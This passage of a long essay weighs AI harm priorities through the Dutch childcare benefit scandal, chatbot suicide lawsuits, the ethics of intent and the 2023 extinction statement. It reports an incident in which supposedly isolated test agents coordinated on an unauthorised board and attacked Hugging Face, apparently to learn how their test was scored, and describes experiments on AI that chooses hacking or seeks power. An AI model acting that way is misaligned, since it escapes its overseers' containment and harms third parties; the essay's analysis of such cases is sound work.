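The defence gives contemporaries priority over people who may never be born, but it doesn't obviously favour Programme A over Programme B. All 8 billion people whom B protects certainly exist. Each is like the person facing the gun, but with a much lower chance of dying. Zameska uses a version of the ex post view that does not discount complaints for improbability, so each of them would have a full complaint of death. B's beneficiaries would then have complaints as strong as those of A's beneficiaries, and there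 would be far more of them. Other ex post theorists do discount, partly because an undiscounted complaint from one islander under a flight path could be enough to ground every plane that might crash there.

### Why the pull of a known victim doesn't settle the question

People generally favour identified victims, a tendency called the identified-victim effect, which Zameska describes as durable. The standard example is a trapped miner, whose rescue attracts money that could have paid for safety measures protecting future miners. The existence of this effect doesn't show whether people are right to respond this way.

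How much sympathy a person arouses can also differ from how strong their claim is. A photograph may make a victim more vivid without changing anyone's risk. On Steuwer's view, the Californian with the genetic predisposition has a full claim despite having no name or face to arouse sympathy. Zameska accordingly defends the preference for known victims only where identification shows that a person really exists, not where it merely makes them more noticeable.

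A donor drawn to Programme A could test their reasons by imagining the 1,000 patients as anonymous numbers on a hospital list. Each patient would still be certain to die without help, so the contractualist argument would be just as strong. If the donor no longer preferred A, their preference had come from the patients' names and faces rather than from that argument.

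## The Dutch child benefits scandal and the claims of people already wronged

A patient on such a list may have a further claim if somebody wronged them and has not put it right. Many Dutch parents have such a claim against their government. Between 2005 and 2019, the country's tax authority falsely accused 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, according to IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*. From 2013, the authority used a self-learning computer model to help choose whom to check. People give several reasons for putting harms like these first, which don't all support the same policy.

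### How the tax authority selected families

The Dutch state introduced the childcare benefit in 2005 and had the tax authority enforce it under strict anti-fraud rules. If parents forgot a signature on a childcare contract or paid their share of the costs late, the authority could treat them as fraudsters and demand large sums back at once. Families fell into debt, and some lost jobs and homes.

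The model scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors. It gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes. The authority later acknowledged that low incomes had also raised the score since at least March 2016, NL Times reported. Officials saw the score but not the information behind it. They suspended the benefits of the families the model selected, and parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

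Officials also used nationality independently of the model. In late 2016 a childminder agency noticed that a tax employee was recording parents' second nationality in an Excel file. When the data protection regulator asked in 2017, the authority denied recording such information, according to NL Times. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that in May 2018 the authority's database still listed the dual nationality of 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted in 2014. The authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to seize funds whether or not an accusation was correct.

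Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal. Better software alone would not have prevented the scandal. Without the model, some families might have escaped a check, but anyone caught making a small mistake would have faced the same rules, and the accusations made before 2013 did not involve the model.

The regulator's chairman concluded in 2020 that "the whole system was set up and used in a discriminatory manner", according to the Associated Press (2020). That December a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found institutional bias and criticised the authorities for hiding information. The government resigned a month later. The regulator later fined the tax office €2.75 million over the nationality data and the finance ministry €3.7 million over a wider blacklist of suspected fraudsters, DutchNews (2022) reported.

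### How far compensation has come

About 69,000 people applied for compensation before the deadline at the end of 2023. The state pays each recognised victim at least €30,000, or more if their assessed damage is greater. The figures below come from Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the responsible minister's written answers to the lower house of parliament in March 2026.

| Recovery operation | Figure |
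|---|---|
| Recognised victims, end of 2025 | 43,753 |
| Average payment after full assessment | About €40,400 |
| Total cost to the end of 2025 | About €6.9 billion |
| Claims for further damage, such as a lost home or job | About 19,000 |
| Of these, settled by March 2026 | 3,300 |
| Times a court ordered a decision by a set date | 17,937 |
| Times the recovery agency missed that date | 14,083 |

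The number of recognised victims does not reliably measure how many people the state wronged. The newspaper NRC, citing seven sources close to the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. At €30,000 each, payments to those parents would total at least €600 million, about a third of the €1.7 billion in basic compensation. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about the wrongful recognitions, and real victims waited longer for help. The agency also made mistakes in the other direction, as its quick first check turned away 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised.

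Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that about 9,000 parents were waiting for a committee that calculates individual damage, which would have needed another 15 years at its usual speed. The government has asked them to switch to faster routes that pay fixed amounts, and hopes to finish by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that it will probably miss that date, and that each year of delay will cost about €200 million. When members of parliament asked how many victims had received enough help to get on with their lives, the minister could not give a number.

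### Four reasons for putting these families first

The harm to these families is certain, so nobody has to multiply it by a guessed probability. But because it has already happened, money can only help repair the damage, and the minister's answer shows that the repair may not succeed.

Similar harm may still be going on, which is another reason for urgency. The regulator said in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). It has since questioned more than 50 of the tax authority's algorithms, but the authority disputes that this makes them unlawful, according to Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025). Ending such practices would mostly protect future applicants, so this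 is a reason for prevention. It differs from the case for preventing a catastrophe in that the state is doing the harm itself. The state can stop using nationality as a risk factor with little difficulty, and it can't excuse itself by pointing to a cause that does more good.

Many of the families were also poor before the authority accused them, and people from ethnic minorities were more likely to suffer. If poverty is the reason for helping them, it applies just as strongly to equally poor families whom nobody has wronged.

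Finally, somebody owes these families repair. Two families might each owe €50,000, one because the tax authority wrongly demanded the money and the other because its shop failed. They are equally badly off, but only the first can demand that the authority clear the debt, and it could do so even if it were rich. By the same reasoning, if NRC is right, the ministry owed nothing to the 20,000 parents it mistakenly recognised as victims, though some may have needed the money badly.

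### Why repair falls on the wrongdoer

A duty to prevent harm can fall on anyone able to help. A duty of repair arises from a past wrong, and the wrongdoer owes it to the people wronged. Philosophers since Aristotle have called this corrective justice and distinguished it from distributive justice, which concerns how a society divides benefits and burdens.

One argument for placing the duty on the wrongdoer is that somebody must bear the loss, and otherwise it stays with a person who did nothing to deserve it. Repair may also partly consist of returning the victim's own property. The Joop opinion piece *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel* objects even to the word "compensation" because it makes repayment sound generous, when the state took income that parents were entitled to. Some of what victims need can also come only from the wrongdoer. A charity could pay off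 a family's debts, but it couldn't withdraw the state's accusation of fraud.

In this case taxpayers fund the compensation, though most of them accused nobody and some are victims themselves. The usual justification is that the state still owes its debts when the government changes, as a company does when its managers change. That is reasonable for money, but it leaves open whether individual officials should answer for what they did.

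A remedy also has to address the specific wrong done. Amnesty complained that the €30,000 scheme offered no redress for discrimination, so a parent whom the model selected partly because of her nationality might get her money back but no remedy for the discrimination.

It is harder to decide how far the duty extends. A mother received €197,092, and her three children received between €6,000 and €8,000 each from a separate scheme. A court in The Hague held that the state was liable to the children too, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. The benefit rules protect only the parent who applies, but the state also has a duty to consider children's interests, and it could foresee that its demands would affect the whole family. The court treated the case as exceptional, and other children would have to show that the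 state had been careless towards them as well.

### Whether the debt competes with preventing a catastrophe

The Dutch government pays for the recovery operation out of its general budget, so the money could have gone to something else, including AI safety. But a debt is morally different from other spending options. Someone who owes a neighbour €100 may not give it to a malaria charity just because the charity would do more good with it. On this view, a state should first set aside what it owes, and only then compare how much good different programmes would do with the rest.

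Debts do not always take priority. Most people would let a debtor delay repayment to deal with an emergency, as long as the debtor paid afterwards. Someone with the catastrophe-focused view could argue that advanced AI is such an emergency.

The Dutch government doesn't seem to face that choice. It had set aside about €11.3 billion for the whole operation after returning money it failed to spend in 2025. The delays come largely from a shortage of capacity to handle claims. The foundation that most parents chose to handle their claims for further damage was settling about 300 a month in September 2026 and needed to settle at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Cancelling a grant for AI safety research would do little to shorten the delays. Ministers' and parliament's attention may be scarcer than money, but nobody has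 shown that work on catastrophic risk draws it away from the parents.

The duty to repair the harm also falls only on those who caused it. A private foundation that never harmed these parents has no such duty, so it would need some other reason to choose them over Programme B. The same is true of most of the researchers, donors and foreign governments who argue about AI priorities. But a company whose own product has injured people can't refuse to compensate them on the grounds that its safety research saves more lives in expectation.

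### Whether catastrophe victims would be worse off

Concern for the worst off gives less support to the harm-focused view than one might expect, because most people killed in a catastrophe would lose decades of life. (In Bostrom's timing model, giving extra weight to the badly off even favoured building superintelligence sooner.)

Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone alive is 30 and will live to 70 unless a catastrophe kills them. Suppose too that repair does a wronged parent as much good as five extra years of good life, raising the parent's lifetime total from 50 to 55. Programme B saves 80,000 lives in expectation, or 3.2 million years of life, which is as much good as repair would do for 640,000 parents.

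A prioritarian could value each life at the square root of its good years, so that an extra year counts for more in a worse life. Programme B then does as much good as repair for about 670,000 parents, since a person killed at 30 ends up worse off than a parent with 50 good years. The figure falls to about 550,000 if the prioritarian instead considers people's prospects before the outcome is known, because almost everyone can then expect about 70 years. Giving more weight to the worse off would push the two figures further apart. The result therefore depends on whether "the worst off" means the people who are badly off now or those who may end up badly off. Contractualists face a similar choice between ex ante and ex post claims.

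Some defenders of present victims may be concerned about inequality rather than how much each person loses. The risk model put an additional burden on people who already had less money and power than others. Extinction would leave nobody below anybody else, so a concern for equality alone gives no reason to prevent it. That is a serious objection to caring only about equality, but someone can value equality and survival separately.

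Extinction would also leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. This is a good argument for acting in advance, particularly since the threat of liability can't make a developer careful if no victim would survive to sue. It is a weaker argument for postponing repair. Children in Amsterdam wait an average of 15 months for municipal support, and later payment can't give them back that part of their childhood. Short timelines make the delay worse, because a family still waiting when a catastrophe came would never receive what the state owed it.

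### Whether tolerated injustice weakens safeguards

People with the harm-focused view also reply that a state that tolerates a known injustice may weaken what the other side needs to protect against catastrophe: regulators that can get honest answers, courts whose orders governments obey, and officials who listen to warnings.

The Dutch case offers some evidence that these institutions were weak. The tax authority gave its regulator a false answer about nationality, and the recovery agency missed almost four in five court-set deadlines. Officials ignored warnings during the original scandal and, according to NRC, again during the recovery. The government has also decided to keep a new discrimination test for public bodies voluntary. About 80% of parents claiming further damage chose the independent foundation, although it took about 180 days per claim, compared with about 45 through the government's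 own website. Distrust of the government is a likely reason, but some parents may have preferred to tell their story to a person.

None of this shows that leaving the injustice unrepaired caused the weakness, because institutions that were already weak could have produced both the scandal and the slow recovery. A better test would compare countries that repaired similar wrongs quickly with countries that didn't, to see whether people in the first group trusted and obeyed later safety rules more.

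The scandal became public in 2018, and the government will probably still be paying victims in 2028. If a catastrophe could come within five years, gradually repairing public trust may take too long to prevent it. But the slow compensation is also a reason not to rely on any new safeguard that a state must build in a hurry.

The reply also makes justice for the parents a means to making AI safeguards work better. If an experiment showed that compensating the parents had no effect on the safeguards, someone who supported compensation only for that reason would stop supporting it, but the Dutch state would still owe the parents the money.

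## Chatbot deaths, an unplanned attack by AI agents, and the moral weight of intent

The way the Dutch tax authority tried to catch fraudsters harmed innocent families. Most people would think worse of the officials if they had intended that harm. It is less clear whether the harm itself would then have been worse and more urgent to prevent. The question matters in the AI debate because some of the harms people compare are deliberate, while no AI company wants its systems to kill everyone.

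Two cases test how much intent matters. Parents sued chatbot makers over the suicides of two teenagers. In July 2026, AI agents attacked a company during a test, although nobody had ordered them to.

### From intention to pure accident

The table below lists levels of responsibility for a harm, from wanting it to causing it by pure accident, which carries no responsibility. The Model Penal Code, which American legal scholars published in 1962 as a template for criminal statutes, distinguishes the first four.

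| Level | State of mind | A driver who kills a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Aims at the harm, as an end or as a means | Steers at the pedestrian |
| Foreseen side effect | Doesn't aim at the harm but is practically certain it will happen | Escapes from the police through a packed crowd |
| Recklessness | Knows of an unjustified risk and takes it | Races through a red light |
| Negligence | Misses a risk that a careful person would have noticed | Hasn't had the brakes checked for years |
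| Pure accident | Misses a risk that a careful person would have missed too | Has a first, unforeseeable seizure |

Philosophers disagree about how much it matters whether a death was intended or only foreseen. Defenders of the doctrine of double effect think it is worse to aim at a death than to accept one as the side effect of a worthwhile aim. They usually compare a pilot who bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale with one who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that as many civilians nearby will die. Critics reply that the civilians lose just as much either way, and that what matters is whether the military gain was worth their deaths.

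Recklessness requires knowingly taking a risk without a good enough reason. A surgeon who knows an operation is dangerous isn't reckless to perform it on a consenting patient who would otherwise die.

Exposing more people to a risk can also move an act up the ladder. A chatbot, like the vaccine for 100 million children, may pose only a tiny risk to each user while its maker can be practically certain that some users will die. Car makers are in the same position, so this knowledge doesn't by itself condemn a company. But the company has to show that its product is worth having despite the deaths and that it took reasonable steps to prevent them.

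### The suits over Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had formed a deep attachment to chatbots on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She claimed that the service lacked proper safeguards and did not respond adequately when her son began to express thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). She also told Congress that the platform had no way to alert an adult (CBS News, *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*).

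Character.AI's defence relied on the right to free speech. In May 2025 the court allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed, but the parties settled before it ruled on the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. They announced the settlement in January 2026 without disclosing its terms. In October, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI had gone bankrupt. Unless the settlement falls through, no court will decide in Garcia's case what the companies knew.

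Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling his parents about them. OpenAI already had technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material, and the parents say the company chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

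OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's response that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The Raines are suing partly under strict product liability, which can make a company owe damages for a defective product even if it took every care. According to Mondaq, it remained undecided in Garcia's case whether a chatbot counts as a product. If ChatGPT isn't one, the family may have to prove fault.

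The Raine case is still far from a verdict. A California court has coordinated it with similar suits against OpenAI, which numbered about two dozen by July 2026. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that the number could soon reach 50 and that the litigation could last for years. In August, the judge approved the team of lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

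Neither family, in its reported claims, accuses a company of wanting a boy to die. Garcia's allegations about missing safeguards describe negligence, or recklessness if the company knew how children were using its bots. She said her son "was just collateral damage" in a big experiment, a remark Wilkins quotes from the New York Times in *Google Settles With Families Who Say It Killed Their Teen Children*. In war, "collateral damage" usually refers to a foreseen side effect.

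The Raines' claim about the blocking technology points more clearly to recklessness because it concerns a decision. To prove recklessness, they would need evidence that OpenAI's staff understood the danger when they made that decision. OpenAI's main answer is that it didn't contribute to the death. If that is correct, the company can't have killed someone recklessly or with any other degree of fault.

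The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists four coordinated suits that allege a breach of California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, one of which also alleges manslaughter. The plaintiffs use these alleged breaches to support negligence claims, so even in these suits they don't necessarily have to show that OpenAI wanted anyone to die.

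In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims and releasing one model after another with too little testing. The complaints rely on whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI should have known its products were dangerous. "Should have known" describes negligence, but proof that executives received warnings and ignored them would support a finding of recklessness.

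### The attack on Hugging Face

The states also complain about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and cite an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

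The testing organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

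OpenAI didn't aim at this outcome, and nothing suggests that the attack was practically certain to happen. Isolating the agents was a precaution, but it also shows that OpenAI saw some danger in letting them roam. The company was reckless if its engineers had spotted the weakness in the isolation and ran the test anyway without a good reason, negligent if they missed a weakness that a careful engineer would have spotted, and otherwise merely unlucky. Iowa's attorney general has brought a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents, so a court may have to examine this.

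A repeat of the attack would be harder to excuse. OpenAI has known since July that its agents can leave a test and act together, so it couldn't claim that it hadn't foreseen the danger.

OpenAI did not intend the attack, but the agents selected it as a step towards a goal, much as a chess program gives up a piece in order to win. That makes it different from a brake failure, even if one doubts that a machine has the kind of intentions that deserve blame.

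### Accident, misuse and structure

People often divide AI risks into misuse, in which people use AI unethically, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways that nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this division focuses on the last step before the harm. They add structural risk, which arises when technology changes circumstances in ways that push even competent, well-meaning people into dangerous choices. Some historians think railways did this before the First World War, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

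One test for a structural risk is whether the danger would remain about the same if a single person had behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

Their main example is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash a technical accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to the project.

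The engineers' choice looks reckless because they disabled a safety device whose purpose they understood. According to the structural explanation, other engineers under the same pressure might well have done the same. That is a reason to change the pressure through regulation or legal liability, but it doesn't show that the engineers were blameless.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objects to the word "accident". He writes that "a known side-effect is not an accident", and argues that calling an AI catastrophe one would absolve the people who built and released the system, although they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did.

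Several researchers replied that people often blame someone for an accident. Rohin Shah gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which everyone calls accidents even though many people blame Boeing. He thought calling a harm "structural" was more likely to excuse those involved, since it suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when competition will keep pushing them to be less careful.

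Steven Byrnes defended the distinction for a different reason. In his experience, newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone assume that somebody wants it to, even after he has repeatedly explained otherwise. He argued that they need a simple word for a disaster that nobody wants. Olivier Coutu objected that a child who breaks a vase and says it was an accident is asking not to be blamed. Byrnes replied that the child is asking for less blame than if they had broken it on purpose, and that a parent can agree and still say the child should have been more careful.

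Another contributor proposed replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Rob Bensinger replied that researchers would then check whether they felt reckless, find that they didn't, and conclude that the warning was about someone else. He preferred "accident" because it keeps attention on the AI system, though he admitted that the word makes destroying the world sound like breaking a plate.

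Much of this disagreement is about the connotations of "accident", and both sides can accept that a developer may be to blame for a disaster it didn't want. But Krueger's complaint is justified where the word obscures what the developer knew. "Accident" covers the bottom three levels of the ladder, and someone who knowingly ran a risk is much more to blame than someone who couldn't have foreseen it.

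### Counting harms by intent

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts real incidents into six categories. Three cover intentional harm: systems designed to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional categories are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is used. Hoffmann's example of integration harm is a Starbucks scheduling program that saved the company money and left workers with unpredictable hours.

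Hoffmann studied a random sample of 200 incidents from a public database and found that most came from unintentional mechanisms. She linked 89 to AI failures, by far the most common category. Another 48 were either misuse or harm by design, but she couldn't tell which because outsiders didn't know what model the culprits had used. Someone intended harm in those cases, but it is unclear whether the developer did.

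These counts are weak evidence of how often developers were reckless. Hoffmann describes intent as a spectrum that includes negligence and "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm", but outsiders rarely know what a developer was thinking, so she treats harm as unintentional in doubtful cases. The database also depends on press reports, which favour dramatic cases, so it may understate less striking harms such as those caused by the scheduling program.

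*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the risks that experts have written about. Their group, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and could classify 1,480 of them by cause. Of these, 35% were intentional and 35% unintentional, and the documents left the rest unclear. The figures aren't weighted by how likely or serious each risk is, so a sentence about plagiarism can count as much as one about extinction.

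The two schemes could also classify the same event in opposite ways. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whether the one pursuing it is a person or an AI system. Hoffmann's scheme calls harm intentional only if a person meant it. The Hugging Face attack could therefore count as intentional in the first scheme and as an AI failure in the second. Statistics about "intentional" AI harm are hard to interpret unless they specify whose intention they refer to.

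### How people assign cause and blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on whose intention matters to ordinary people. British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved. The second experiment, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI system decided for itself. The table gives the average ratings.

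| What happened | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user told it to make money, and it chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| It decided by itself to seek power, and chose hacking to get money | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The first row describes misuse, and the other two describe misalignment, in which an AI system acts against what people want. Participants put most of the blame on whoever had chosen the crime, whether person or machine. It made no significant difference whether the AI system had also chosen its own goal. Participants still assigned the user an average blame of 49 in the last row, where the user had asked for nothing harmful.

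In the third experiment, the researchers swapped the roles. A person who hacked banks on an AI system's orders received a blame rating of about 87, compared with 47 for an AI system that obeyed a person. A person who was told only to make money and chose hacking received about 94, whereas an AI system that made the same choice had received 74. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to refuse than an AI system.

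The fourth experiment added the developer, the party the lawsuits are about. In one version, the developer's own tests showed the system could attack banks, and it released the system anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it never ran the tests. Participants judged the developer highly responsible in both versions. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the user's request had been innocent, but left their ratings of the AI system much the same.

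The Hugging Face attack resembles the second row of the table, since people set the task and the agents chose a harmful way of doing it. The experiments suggest that the public would blame the agents heavily but still hold OpenAI responsible. However, the experiments used a single story about stolen money, and people might respond differently to a death. Participants were also told exactly what each party had done, whereas the two sides in the chatbot suits dispute those facts.

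### Whether intent makes a harm worse

Carro and Lagnado asked who was to blame for a harm. In earlier experiments, the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske studied how bad people judge a harm to be (*Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, 2013). Participants read about identical harms caused either deliberately or not. They judged the deliberate ones to be worse and put a higher price on the damage, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. The effect came from their wish to blame somebody. Ames and Fiske warned that people may concentrate on intentional harms and neglect others that do just as much damage.

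Overestimating a financial loss is a mistake whatever one's moral view. But a person can estimate the loss correctly and still think a deliberate harm is worse than an accidental one, because its victim has suffered a wrong as well as a loss. A murderer treats someone's life as worthless or as a tool, which doesn't happen when a faulty boiler kills someone. On this view, a murder makes the world worse than an equally painful accidental death does, so it makes sense to spend more on preventing the murder.

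There are also practical reasons to give priority to deliberate harm. People who want to do harm will often try again and look for ways around a safeguard, and their crimes spread fear beyond their victims. Hoffmann adds that a motivated culprit gives regulators a clear target. But these reasons concern the consequences of deliberate harm, and they would no longer apply if an accident were as likely to recur and as easy to prevent.

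The opposing argument is that a death is equally bad whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a murderer has poisoned ten people in one house, a faulty boiler is poisoning eleven in another, and an ambulance can reach only one house in time. Anyone who thinks intent makes a death more than 10% worse must send the ambulance to the ten. That is hard to justify to the eleven, who each have just as much to lose.

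One can accept this and still think murder is much worse than a fatal mistake. Intent may affect what people are allowed to do and how they should be punished, without affecting whom a rescuer should save. The Raines could then have a stronger complaint against a reckless company than against a careless one, and perhaps a claim to more damages (the Dutch case showed why a duty of repair falls on the wrongdoer). But a fund deciding which future deaths to prevent would have no reason to give some of them more weight than others.

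In the fund example, Programme B saves 80 times as many lives in expectation as Programme A. Even if intent makes deaths worse, it would reverse this result only when the 1,000 deaths that Programme A prevents are deliberate and each counts more than 80 times as much as a death that Programme B prevents. Suppose a deliberate death counts 100 times as much as a pure accident, and a death from recklessness 10 times as much. Programme A then scores 100,000. Programme B scores 80,000 if extinction would be a pure accident, but 800,000 if it would result from recklessness.

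Judging AI harms by intent also groups them differently than the two views of AI risk do. The Israeli military's use of Lavender to select people to kill was deliberate, and Hoffmann counts targeting systems as harm by design, though she notes that militaries may use them lawfully against combatants. Biased hiring software usually harms people without anyone meaning it to. A terrorist who used AI to cause mass death would intend a catastrophe. Someone who puts deliberate wrongs first should therefore care more about Lavender and the terrorist than about the hiring software.

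### Developers who state the odds

How culpable a developer would be for a catastrophe depends partly on what it believed about the danger. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. One employee's estimate is not the company's, but suppose a company's leaders accepted such a figure and carried on. If AI then killed everyone, it would not be a mere accident, because the leaders knowingly took the risk. They would have been reckless unless they had a good enough reason for taking it.

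Developers might appeal to the benefits, as in Bostrom's calculation, though the people at risk have not consented. More often, they argue that others would build the technology anyway and take less care. If the danger would be 12% if a careful company stayed out and 10% if it took part, the company could say that it was making everyone safer. But four companies could each say this truthfully even if together they created all of the danger.

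This is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, since no single company could remove the danger by stopping. Each company therefore has a partial excuse, but only if the others really are unwilling to stop. A company that uses this excuse should welcome a workable arrangement that would restrain them all. If it opposed every such arrangement, it could no longer blame the competition.

If stated odds count as evidence of recklessness, developers who never estimate the danger could claim to have been merely negligent. The law limits this excuse, since courts can treat someone who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if they had known it. Carro and Lagnado's participants also judged the developer who skipped the safety tests about as harshly as the one who ignored the results. The comparison isn't perfect, because the user had asked for a crime in one version and not in the other.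 But if judges and juries respond the same way, a company will gain little by choosing not to find out how dangerous its system is.

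## From the 2023 extinction statement to the AI summits: who decides which risks count

The heads of AI companies have also helped choose which AI risks governments discuss. On 30 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Five months later, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. Critics complained that this agenda neglected harms AI was already causing and that too few people had set it. The second complaint could be justified even if the signatories were right about the danger.

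### Two appeals and a reply

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote the sentence to make it easier for people to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. Besides the company heads, the signatories of its *Statement on AI Risk* included Geoffrey Hinton, Bill Gates, a member of the US Congress and several Chinese professors. No leader of Meta signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The release calls it crucial to address harms that people already feel, but extinction is the only AI risk the statement mentions.

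Most of the traceable money came from Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the 2023 forecasting study. The Center for AI Safety received $5.16 million in November 2022 (Open Philanthropy, *Center for AI Safety*) and another $4.03 million in April 2023, the month before the statement (Good Ventures, *Center for AI Safety*). Both grants were for general support, so they don't show that the foundation asked for a statement.

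An earlier appeal had gone further. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (Daily Nous, 2023) reprints the wording. Elon Musk signed the letter, and his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* adds that some signatures were fake, including that of China's president, Xi Jinping.

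The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the 2021 paper on large language models that had led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru and her co-authors, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied within days on the website of Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They said the letter ignored worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power (DAIR, 2023). Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

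The four authors agreed with the letter that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions, and thought the same of academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money. They wanted a say for the people AI already affects most, such as migrants subject to automated border controls, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers traumatised by filtering what AI systems produce.

A donor's interests are a reason to examine a claim more carefully, but they don't make it false, and people on every side of this dispute have interests. DAIR received $1 million from the Ford Foundation in 2021 and another $1.1 million in August 2023. Nick Clegg, president of global affairs at Meta, which had stayed out of the extinction statement, warned that speculative predictions might crowd out nearer problems. His position suited Meta's interests, since the company faced calls to restrict advanced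 models.

### The guest list at Bletchley Park

The first summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, cost the British government £27.7 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. One of the summit's aims, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023*, was to consider AI's risks, "especially at the frontier of development". Three of the four round tables on risk dealt with dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and the fourth with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias and job losses.

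That division of labour makes some sense, because extinction would affect every country, while a biased benefits system mostly affects the country that runs it. But it also determined which dangers ministers spent two days discussing.

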